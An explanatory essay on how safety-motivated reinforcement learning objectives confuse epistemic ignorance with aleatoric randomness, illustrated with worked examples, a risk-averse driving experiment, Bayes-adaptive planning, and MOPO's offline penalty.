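# Conflating ignorance with randomness in safety-motivated objectives

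## Two kinds of uncertainty and the objectives that penalize them

Designers of artificial agents often try to make them safe by penalizing actions whose outcomes the agent cannot predict well. This uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that the agent lacks knowledge that more data would supply, or aleatoric, meaning that the process involves chance that no amount of data removes. Many safety-motivated objectives penalize the sum of the two. An agent that follows such an objective may avoid something it could easily have learned about, or expect its errors to average out when it will in fact repeat them.

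An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and a reward is a number that scores each step. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process. Each action in each state leads to a next state with some fixed probability, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In practice the agent usually has to estimate these probabilities from data. The estimate is a learned model, which takes a state and an action and predicts what comes next.

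Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same forecast. Badings and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that accelerates with a fixed force. Small random effects that nobody can predict make the car's speed vary from one run to the next, and this variation is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and weighing the car would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

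### Splitting the spread of a forecast

For example, an agent might have three actions to choose from. Action A gives a reward of 0 or 10, decided by a new fair coin flip each time. Action B gives the same reward every time, either 0 or 10, but the agent does not know which and considers them equally likely. A safe action always gives a reward of 4.

The agent's predictive distribution is its overall forecast of an outcome, averaged over all the models it thinks possible. For A there is one model, the fair coin. For B there are two, "always 0" and "always 10", and averaging them gives a one-half chance of each payoff. The two forecasts are therefore identical, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with coins. An agent that considers every possible bias equally likely and an agent that is certain the coin is fair both predict heads with probability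 one half, so averaging over models removes the information about which agent is ignorant.

To recover that information one has to look at the models before averaging them. The usual tool is the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied to neural networks. For a payoff Y it reads:

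Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | model)] + Var(E[Y | model])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(Y | model)], is the variance that would remain if a given model were true, averaged over the models according to how plausible each is. The epistemic part, Var(E[Y | model]), measures how widely the models' mean forecasts differ. For action A the sum is 25 + 0, since the only model is a coin with variance 25. For action B it is 0 + 25, because the payoff is certain under either model and the two means are 0 and 10.

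Entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability, splits in a parallel way:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | model)] + I(Y; model)

The aleatoric term is the average entropy that would remain in the payoff if the agent knew the true model. The epistemic term is the mutual information between payoff and model, which is the average amount by which learning the true model would reduce the payoff's entropy. A and B each have one bit of total entropy, all aleatoric for A and all epistemic for B. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the payoffs, not their sizes. If B paid 0 or 100, its entropy would still be one bit, while its variance would rise from 25 to 2,500.

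The choice between variance and entropy can follow from the agent's task and loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from its best action. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, it is the entropy.

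Averaging over every plausible neural network is rarely feasible, so engineers train several separately and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much their predictions differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. For numerical forecasts, disagreement can be measured as the variance of the members' means. For probabilities, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the typical formula as the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. If two ideal members predict 0 and 10 for action B, their disagreement is the full variance of 25, while for action A both predict a mean of 5 and their disagreement is zero. Real ensembles are less reliable, and Young proves that in some training regimes their disagreement shrinks to zero while ignorance persists.

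Researchers define epistemic uncertainty differently, and their definitions give conflicting results for a belief like the one about B. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the options to two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to minimal if measured by how many models remain. Disagreement seems the more useful measure for an agent that cares about its payoff, because even odds on 0 and 10 give the largest epistemic variance of any belief about a payoff in that range.

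### What common objectives penalize

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) maps 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and lists the variance of the return, the worst-case return and conditional value at risk among the criteria that agents optimize. The simplest objective of this kind is the mean return minus λ times the standard deviation. When the standard deviation comes from the predictive distribution, this objective penalizes total uncertainty. A and B then both score 5 − 5λ, and the agent prefers the safe option, worth 4, to either of them once λ exceeds 0.2.

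Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) contrasts it with value at risk, the payoff the agent reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α. Value at risk limits how often outcomes fall below a threshold, and CVaR also measures how bad those outcomes are. The worst half of outcomes is all zeros for both A and B, so both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 1/2. An agent that applies CVaR to the predictive distribution takes the safe action whenever α is below 5/6.

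Simeone shows that CVaR also equals the lowest expected payoff an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 1/2, the adversary can double the chance of a 0 from one half to certainty. An agent that knows the coin perfectly and is averse to bad luck therefore chooses exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if it distrusted the coin to that degree. This equivalence helps explain why chance and ignorance are so easy to confuse.

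Other objectives do separate the two sources. In robust planning, the designer specifies a set of plausible models, and the agent maximizes its expected payoff under the worst of them. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that such an agent is averse to ignorance and neutral towards chance, which suits a policy that will run many times. Rigter also notes that the agent may give up performance in nearly every case to guard against one unlikely model, and that it ignores the risk of a bad outcome on a single run.

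The reverse is also possible. In the driving agent of *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), each member of an ensemble forecasts a distribution of returns, and the policy maximizes the average of the members' CVaRs. Taken alone, this average penalizes chance within each model and leaves disagreement between models unpenalized, and the framework quantifies epistemic uncertainty separately with the law of total variance. Applied to the example, the objectives give these scores for a single try:

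| Objective | A | B | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| CVaR of the predictive distribution, α = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Worst expected payoff across models | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of each model's CVaR, α = 1/2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

All five start from the same beliefs and differ only in what the agent averages and in what order. It is debatable whether the difference matters when the agent acts only once. Simeone derives that a risk-neutral Bayesian agent acting once needs only the predictive distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that an agent forced to decide may not need to know the source of its uncertainty, but they add that agents can often decline, wait, or act to learn more.

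### The same choice ten times

Suppose the agent now chooses ten times in a row and adds up its payoffs.

| Plan | Average total | Standard deviation | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action every time | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A every time | 50 | 16 | 23 |
| B every time, whatever it pays | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B once, then the safe action if B paid 0 | 68 | 32 | 36 |

With A, good and bad tosses partly cancel. The variances of ten independent tosses add up to 250, so the total has a standard deviation of about 16. With B, nothing cancels because all ten payoffs are equal, and the total is either 0 or 100. An agent that never removes its ignorance about B repeats the same error on every try. The standard deviation of the average payoff for A shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, from 5 to about 1.6 after ten, while for B it stays at 5 however long the agent continues.

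But the agent can remove its ignorance about B by trying it once. If B yields 10, the agent stays with it and collects 100. If B yields 0, the agent switches to the safe action for the remaining nine tries and collects 36. The average is 68, well above every other plan. No such plan exists for A, because one toss doesn't change the forecast for the next.

With λ at 0.5, an agent that applies a total-uncertainty penalty to each try separately takes the safe action on the first try. It learns nothing about B, so it faces the same comparison on every later try and ends with a total of 40. Risk aversion alone does not justify this result. If the same agent applied the same penalty to the ten-try total, and took into account that it could switch, trying B would score 68 − 16 = 52 against 40. Evaluated this way, B is worth trying for any λ below 0.875, whereas the per-try penalty rules it out for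 any λ above 0.2.

Strong enough aversion does favor the safe action even when applied to the whole sequence. The worst tenth of outcomes averages 36 under the trial plan and 40 under the safe one, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1 would forgo the trial. These figures also depend on the agent surviving a bad first try. If a payoff of 0 from B ended the sequence, the trial plan would average 50 with a standard deviation of 50, no better than committing to B blindly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues draw a similar distinction between risks. They classify falling into a hole in a fully predictable environment as an exploration risk, which disappears once the agent knows where the hole is, and randomly slipping as a domain risk, which remains.

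Gathering more data does not reduce epistemic uncertainty if the data carry no information about the outcome being predicted. Young proves this with a construction very close to action B. A hidden bit decides the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where outcomes are coin flips. The agent must predict the outcome in the region it has never sampled. Its epistemic uncertainty stays at one bit no matter how large the dataset grows, though a single observation from the unsampled region would remove it. An agent that always takes the safe action is in the same situation with respect to B.

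This limits objectives that relax as the agent learns. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) has the agent hedge against a range of plausible models that narrows as it learns, so its behavior moves gradually from worst-case caution towards ordinary reward maximization. In the paper's worked example, the agent holds back until it is confident and then switches to the efficient action. This improves on a fixed penalty when evidence arrives on its own. For B, evidence arrives only if the agent acts, so the range would never narrow unless something else prompted the first try.

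Evaluating a whole sequence at once takes more computation, which probably partly explains the popularity of step-by-step objectives. Planners normally use dynamic programming, a method that solves a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) characterizes which attitudes towards unknown transition probabilities are compatible with it. The method stays tractable under worst-case and best-case attitudes, but other attitudes may require the planner to track more states or to nest one risk calculation inside the next.

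### Knight, Ellsberg and the dispute over rationality

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between "risk", where the probabilities can be measured, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational person can treat the two alike, because that person's preferences imply a subjective probability for every event, which plays the same role in decisions as known odds.

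Daniel Ellsberg challenged this view in 1961 with a choice between two urns, which Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) describe in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*. Each urn holds 100 balls, red or black. The first holds 50 of each, and the player doesn't know the mix in the second. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball wins $100. Most people do not mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single set of probabilities fits these choices, because preferring the known urn for either color implies that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to one. Economists call this preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

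Whether it is a mistake remains in dispute. According to Epstein and Seo (2013), Savage's theory is still the dominant model of choice under uncertainty, although critics have attacked it both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should. In a leading alternative, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them, much as a robust planner does. Bradley (2015) argues that Bayesian decision theory can accommodate many of Ellsberg's choices. On this account, people value chances themselves, and the marginal value of a chance can diminish. Someone who values going from no chance to an even chance more than going from an even chance to certainty will prefer A, which is sure to offer an even chance, to B, which offers either certainty or no chance.

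Halevy and Feltkamp offer another explanation, which also involves the repeated game. They accept that on one draw a Bayesian has no reason to prefer either urn. They then suppose two draws, each from an urn of the same composition. With the known mix, a player who bets on red wins nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4. With the unknown mix, if the player considers every composition equally likely, each of those results has a probability of about 1/3. The average is $100 in both cases, but the extreme results are more likely with the unknown urn, so anyone averse to ordinary risk avoids it. Any positive correlation between the draws is enough to produce this preference, as is any small probability that the bet will be repeated. Action B is the limiting case, an urn that is either all red or all black.

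A designer who sides with Savage can accept this argument, because it does not assume a preference for known odds. It shows that a risk-averse agent that cannot adapt should weigh ignorance more heavily than chance whenever its errors will repeat. But an agent that can try B and then switch has reason to prefer B, since starting with B averages 68 and A averages 50. A general dislike of unknown odds would push that agent toward A.

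### Where the boundary lies

Labeling an uncertainty as ignorance or chance requires a view about what the agent could come to know. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take an engineer's standpoint and call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Even a coin toss can change category, because someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict how it lands with better than even odds (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025).

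Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in classification, where two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once the learner has a second. Suppose a small lamp beside action A lights up just before every payoff of 10. The payoff is pure chance for an agent without a camera, but for an agent with one, the variance of 25 is ignorance that disappears once it works out what the lamp means. The choice of model matters too. Kirchhof and colleagues describe fitting a straight line to curved data, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove as long as the model must be a straight line. Some researchers count that error as aleatoric and others as epistemic, and a practitioner who treats it as chance may never try a curve.

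Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude from such cases that two words are not enough for the several distinct quantities researchers use them to describe. Their criticism applies mainly to loose usage. Once a designer has fixed the agent's beliefs, what it can observe, which models it can represent and which actions it may try, the division of the 25 is well defined. But these are design decisions, and a rule that forbids the agent from ever trying B makes its ignorance of B as permanent as the coin's randomness.

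## A risk-averse driver choosing between a known road and an untested shortcut

An agent that tries hard to avoid bad outcomes can still run into a danger that its data happen not to show. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* with a simulated car that can take two routes to a goal on a small grid. The shortcut takes eight steps and crosses three hazard cells, each of which wrecks the car one time in ten, so about 27% of drives end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. Every step costs 1 point, a crash costs 8 points and ends the drive, and reaching the goal earns 40. The detour always returns 14. The shortcut returns 32 on a clean drive and about −11 after a crash, for an average of 20.4.

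A driver who cares only about the average should take the shortcut, but one who maximizes CVaR over the worst tenth of drives should take the detour, because on the shortcut every drive in that tenth is a crash. Both conclusions assume that the driver knows the crash rate. In the experiment, the car has to estimate that rate from a fixed dataset with 1,000 clean crossings of every ordinary cell but only k crossings of each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50.

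### Three agents with the same data

Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The risk-neutral agent takes the share of crashes recorded in each cell as the true crash rate and maximizes the average return. The best-fit CVaR agent uses the same estimates but maximizes CVaR over the worst tenth of drives. The credal agent keeps a range of plausible crash rates for each cell (a "credal set" is a set of plausible probability distributions) and maximizes CVaR under the worst rates in that range.

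A crash rate stays in the range if the observations are at least 15% as likely under that rate as under the best-fitting one. Suppose the car has crossed a cell k times without a crash. The best-fitting rate is then zero, which makes a clean record certain. A rate of p gives that record probability (1 − p)^k, so the highest rate in the range is 1 − 0.15^(1/k). That is 85% after one clean crossing, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

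For each value of k, the researchers drew 150 random datasets and drove every planned route 1,000 times. The risk-neutral agent crashed in about 27% of drives. The best-fit CVaR agent also drove into the hazard while k was small. If the data contain no crash in a cell, its estimated crash rate is zero, and the worst tenth of drives through it looks exactly as good as the average. Such records are common even for dangerous cells, since a cell that wrecks the car one time in ten still has a 43% chance of yielding eight clean crossings out of eight. The credal agent took the detour at every k and never crashed.

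The pattern was the same on a larger map with rarer crashes, where the shortcut crosses twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% crash rate. The best-fit CVaR agent took the shortcut in every dataset with up to 67 observations per cell and in 73% of datasets with 90. It was reliably safe only with 167 or more. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation onward.

The credal agent avoids the shortcut when k is small because the crash rate is uncertain, and when k is large because the rate is known and the risk is too high for it. The designer can adjust these two kinds of caution separately. Narrowing the range of plausible rates to the single best fit gives the best-fit CVaR agent. Keeping the range but averaging over all drives, rather than the worst tenth, gives an ordinary robust planner. That planner would accept the 27% crash rate once the data had established it, because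 the shortcut's average of 20.4 is more than the known road's 14.

### If the hazard cells are harmless

In these experiments the suspicious cells are always dangerous, so avoiding them is always right. Suppose instead that they were safe, and that an agent starts by considering every crash rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (this calculation is not from the paper). After k clean crossings of a cell, its estimated chance of a crash on the next one is 1/(k + 2), so after eight it is 1/10. Over three such cells, the estimated chance of a crash is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

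That is the same figure as for three cells where thousands of crossings have shown a crash rate of one in ten. The two forecasts are identical for a single drive, so an agent that applies CVaR to its predictive distribution rejects both routes for the same reason, even though the route with few recorded crossings may be safe.

The credal agent is even more cautious. After eight clean crossings of each cell, its upper limit on the probability of a crash is 21% per cell, or 51% over the three. Even after fifty, the largest number in the experiment, the limit is 3.7% per cell and 10.8% over the three, high enough that every drive in the worst tenth would be a crash. By the same arithmetic, the shortcut would score better than the detour only after roughly 80 clean crossings of every cell. The credal agent therefore treats a harmless road differently from a dangerous one only if someone supplies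 data from those crossings. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset, and takes the detour because of it, never finds out which kind of road the shortcut is.

The detour is hard to fault on the evidence the agent has. Eight clean crossings do not rule out a serious hazard, and a cautious driver making a single trip has little reason to find out whether there is one. But if the cells are harmless, each detour gives up 18 points, and the losses add up for a car that makes the trip every day.

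### A planner that expects to learn

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes a planner that remains averse to both kinds of uncertainty but takes into account that its beliefs will change. The paper's motivating example is an automated taxi that starts each morning without information about which roads are busy and gathers it while driving. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also cause random delays, which remain however much the taxi learns.

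In an ordinary Markov decision process, the state might be the car's position. In a Bayes-adaptive one, the state also includes everything the agent has observed so far, which determines its current belief about the unknown probabilities. The planner can then compare plans that branch on what the agent will learn, such as "try this road and leave it if it's slow". Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return over all these branches.

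This objective provably guards against both sources of uncertainty at once. Under it, the adversary in Simeone's account of CVaR can make bad models more likely, bad luck within each model more likely, or both. For any possible course of events, the product of the factors by which the adversary scales these two probabilities cannot exceed 1/α. If α is 1/4, for example, the adversary could double both the probability of a bad model and the probability of a bad event within it.

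Planning to learn can change the driver's choice, as a variant of the shortcut example shows. Suppose the car has to make ten trips, and a crash ends only the trip on which it happens. One shortcut has a known crash rate of 27% per trip. Another is untested, with a 73% chance that it is harmless and a 27% chance that it wrecks the car every time. The scores below are again a worked illustration, using the returns from the experiment and CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

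| Plan | One trip | Ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 14 | 140 |
| Known 27% shortcut | 9 | 156 |
| Untested shortcut, taken every time | 9 | 88 |
| Untested shortcut, abandoned after a crash | 9 | 209 |

For one trip the two shortcuts are indistinguishable, and the agent takes the detour. Over ten trips, good and bad luck partly cancel out on the known shortcut but not on the untested one, as with actions A and B. A Bayes-adaptive planner also considers abandoning the untested shortcut after the first crash. In the bad case it loses 11 points once and then collects 14 on each of the nine remaining trips, for a total of 115, while in the good case it collects 320. The worst half of outcomes consists of the whole 27% bad case and 23 percentage points of the good case, so the score is (0.27 × 115 + 0.23 × 320) / 0.5, or about 209. The objective still penalizes ignorance and chance alike,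 but the bad case now involves only one crash.

The result depends on how risk-averse the agent is. In the driving experiment, the agent judges each plan by its worst tenth of outcomes. More than a tenth of the possible outcomes of trying the shortcut and then switching begin with a crash, so that plan scores only 115 and the agent stays on the detour. An agent that foresees it will learn loses only the caution that came from assuming it wouldn't.

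### Betting and road experiments

Rigter and colleagues tested their planner in two simulated tasks against a version that averages over its initial beliefs and plans as if the resulting probabilities were fixed. Both optimized CVaR, so the comparison isolates the effect of tracking beliefs. Each method ran for 2,000 episodes, with the true probabilities redrawn for each one.

In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to six times without knowing the odds. Under its prior belief, it has a 91% chance of winning the first bet. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to 45% after one loss and rises to 95% after one win. The averaged model uses 91% for every bet, so it puts the chance of losing the first two bets at 0.8% when it is really 5%.

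At α = 0.03, the planner on the averaged model lost all its money in the worst 3% of games. The belief-tracking planner kept 9.98 units in the worst 3% and averaged 10.00 overall, so it hardly bet. Merging the two kinds of uncertainty made the agent too bold here, because it treated repeated losses as independent accidents when they were a sign of a bad game. At α = 0.2, the belief-tracking planner did bet, and it averaged 46.8 units against 39.9 for the planner on the averaged model. Their averages over the worst fifth of games, 20.1 and 19.3, were within sampling error of each other. A risk-neutral planner that tracked its beliefs averaged 59.4 overall and 17.1 in the worst fifth.

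The other task is closer to the shortcut. A car crosses a network of highways, main roads, streets and lanes, where the frequency of slow stretches on each type of road is unknown. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, and a stretch of lane takes 7 or 8. Under the prior, one stretch in six is slow, so the average is 4.3 for the highway and 7.2 for the lane. A slow first stretch raises the highway's estimated average to 8.3, making the lane the better choice, while a fast one lowers it to 3.3. A planner that accounts for these updates can start on the highway and leave it if the first stretch is slow.

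At α = 0.2, the belief-tracking planner scored 27.8 in the worst fifth of drives, against 20.4 for the averaged model, and its overall average was slightly higher, at 38.3 against 36.6. At α = 0.03, it scored 23.5 in the worst 3% of drives, against 20.7, with nearly equal overall averages. This improvement takes a lot of computation. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, so the planner searches only the most promising branches. A more exhaustive method took over two hours on the betting game and could not be run on the road network.

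They also apply CVaR to the total return, and this choice matters. Rigter's thesis compares it with applying CVaR afresh at every step, which is easier to compute but can be much more conservative. In his example, two successive random steps lead to four equally likely final costs, and the worst half of these outcomes has an average cost of 3. Applying the same measure step by step gives 4, because it counts only the worse outcome at each step. Researchers are still developing step-by-step planners. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) considers agents that cannot observe their state directly, and replaces the expected cost of each action under the agent's current belief with its CVaR. This objective penalizes the agent for its uncertainty at every step until an observation resolves it.

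### Penalizing ignorance but not chance

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, penalize uncertainty about the model and leave chance alone. They argue that this suits applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Their agent first computes the mean return of a policy under each plausible model, which averages out chance, and only then applies risk aversion across the models:

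Score = (1/β) log E[exp(β × mean return under the model)]

The outer average runs over the agent's belief about the models, and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. The known shortcut has only one model, so its score is that model's mean, 20.4, and the agent takes it despite the 27% crash rate. The untested shortcut has two possible models, with means of 32 and −11. With β at −0.1, its score is 1.7, and the agent takes the detour. The agent therefore accepts a danger it is sure of but avoids the same danger when it only suspects it.

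An objective that applies the risk-averse utility directly to the return and then averages over models depends only on the predictive distribution. It therefore penalizes total uncertainty and gives both shortcuts the same score of 1.7. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis contrast this objective with their own and incorrectly describe it as sensitive only to chance.

Their experiments offer only modest support for the method. In a grid world with water tiles that end the episode, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing slightly in the number of falls. In a task about when to take a financial option, the agent with the mildest aversion, β = −0.001, was overly cautious, while those with β at −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral learner. One would expect the opposite order. The authors do conclude that risk-averse policies explore less, which follows naturally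 from an objective that penalizes ignorance and does not reward the agent for reducing it.

### Why avoidance outlasts recklessness

An agent that ignores its own ignorance acts recklessly, but it can learn from the results. On the larger map, the best-fit CVaR agent became safe once the dataset contained enough crashes. A car that kept learning on the road would add such records itself, by crashing. An agent that treats its ignorance as a fixed risk makes the opposite error and permanently avoids unfamiliar roads, because it never collects the observations that could correct it.

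Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes it as a bias that arises when people stop sampling whatever has gone badly for them. For example, if consumers avoid products with poor reviews, few people buy those products and write better reviews, so an unfair bad review lasts longer than an unfair good one. The driver's case is more extreme, since eight crossings without a bad experience can be enough to keep it away.

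Making the penalty shrink with data does not solve the problem by itself. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) study an agent that applies CVaR to its uncertainty about the model. They prove that the gap between its cautious estimate and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the gap. But the proof assumes that observations keep accumulating for the actions under evaluation. They point out that an agent that always follows its current best policy does not explore enough.

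Wang and Zhou's remedy is to add randomness to the estimate. An agent concerned with the worst tenth of models draws ten plausible values for each action from its belief, scores the action by the lowest of the ten, and picks the action with the highest score. The draws vary much more for an unfamiliar action than for a familiar one, so an unfamiliar action's lowest value is usually poor but occasionally good enough for the agent to try it. A more risk-averse agent draws more values and tries unfamiliar actions less often. Wang and Zhou prove that, for a class of repeated one-step choices, the average reward lost per round compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero.

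The guarantee covers choices where a bad trial reduces the reward by a bounded amount and the next round begins as usual. If the car can survive its crashes, it is reasonable to take the shortcut occasionally to find out whether the road is safe. If one crash could end the series, information about the shortcut would have to come from another source, such as a mentor who already knows the road.

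## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning: MOPO and 1R2R

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as human demonstrations or the logs of an earlier controller. It can be used when trial and error is too dangerous or expensive. The agent cannot gather more experience, so if the data do not show what an action leads to, it stays ignorant of the outcome throughout training. Most offline methods respond with pessimism, lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

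### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. They train it by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one state is the recorded reward plus the Q-function's own estimate for the next state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this goes wrong on a fixed dataset. The data contain only the actions that the earlier policy took, but the targets use the actions that the new policy would choose. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, which is often an out-of-distribution action (one unlike anything in the data) whose value the Q-function overestimates. An agent with access to the environment would try the action, receive less reward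 than estimated and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains, and bootstrapping spreads it to the estimates for earlier states.

This happens even if the errors average zero. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are all worth 5, and their estimated values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by about 3.1 on average.

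The damage can be severe. Kumar and colleagues report scores for algorithms trained on data from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Plain imitation scored 109.0, while soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no built-in pessimism about missing data, scored 0.7.

An agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model has the same problem. Its policy drifts towards states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards, which researchers call model exploitation. In both cases the cause is missing data, so a penalty meant to prevent the problem should be large where the agent is ignorant and shrink as data accumulate. Randomness in a thoroughly sampled region doesn't mislead the agent about the average outcome.

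### MOPO's penalty measures noise

Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced one of the first model-based methods of this kind in *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization, 2020). They train an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a bell curve, with its own mean and standard deviation, for the reward and for each variable in the next state. The policy then trains on short runs simulated by these networks.

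The theory behind MOPO calls for a penalty on model error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the argument: a policy's true return is at least its return in the model minus a term for the difference between the model and reality. If the penalty is at least as large as that difference everywhere, the policy cannot do worse in reality than its penalized score in the model. But nobody can measure the difference without access to the environment, so the practical algorithm uses a substitute:

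Penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here σᵢ(s, a) contains the standard deviations that network i predicts for action a in state s, and the bars combine them into a single number. The penalty is therefore the largest noise that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues intended it to cover both kinds of uncertainty and acknowledged that it lacks theoretical guarantees.

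Predicted noise estimates chance, because training widens a network's bell curve where recorded outcomes vary and narrows it where they are consistent. Suppose the dataset contains many trials of action A, the coin flip between 0 and 10. Every network learns a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and a million more trials would not change the penalty. Now suppose the dataset contains no trials of action B, which either always gives 0 or always gives 10. Half of the networks might predict 0 and the other half 10, all with no noise. The penalty would then be zero, although the networks disagree completely. They could also predict a lot of noise for B, since no data constrain their predictions there.

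Other penalties would rank the same two actions differently. MOReL, a method that Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses the largest gap between the networks' mean predictions. The ensemble standard deviation combines the networks' disagreement with their average predicted noise, according to the law of total variance. With λ at 0.5 and the safe action still worth 4, the three penalties give these scores (a worked illustration):

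| Penalty | A | B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 2.5 | 5 | B |
| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 5 | 0 | A |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.5 | Safe action |

MOPO's penalty steers the agent away from the action it understands and towards the one it knows nothing about.

### Why it works on deterministic benchmarks

Real networks do better than this example suggests. Lu and colleagues tested how well six penalties track the model's actual errors on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, many from simulated walking robots. They trained models on data from one policy and measured the models' errors on data from other policies controlling the same robot. For a two-legged running robot, MOPO's penalty had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true error, MOReL's had 0.79 and the ensemble standard deviation had 0.82. For the one-legged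 hopper, the figures were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79. Two penalties based on differences between the networks' full probability distributions did much worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.36.

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues trained policies without any penalty, selected those that exploited the model most, and replayed their imagined runs in the real simulator. For the running robot, the correlations for the same three penalties fell to between 0.58 and 0.61. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors that actually arise in offline learning needs further work.

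Predicted noise can track ignorance this well because the robots in these tests are deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so the true noise is zero and any spread a network predicts reflects its failure to fit the data. These failures are probably more common where data are scarce or the motion is complicated. In a random environment, the penalty also includes real noise, which does not indicate error. Lu and colleagues point out that offline model-based research had so far covered only deterministic environments.

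This also limits what their comparison can show about merging ignorance with randomness. The ensemble standard deviation, which generally tracked errors best, is a penalty on total uncertainty. But in a deterministic environment, a penalty on total uncertainty and a penalty on ignorance target the same thing, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

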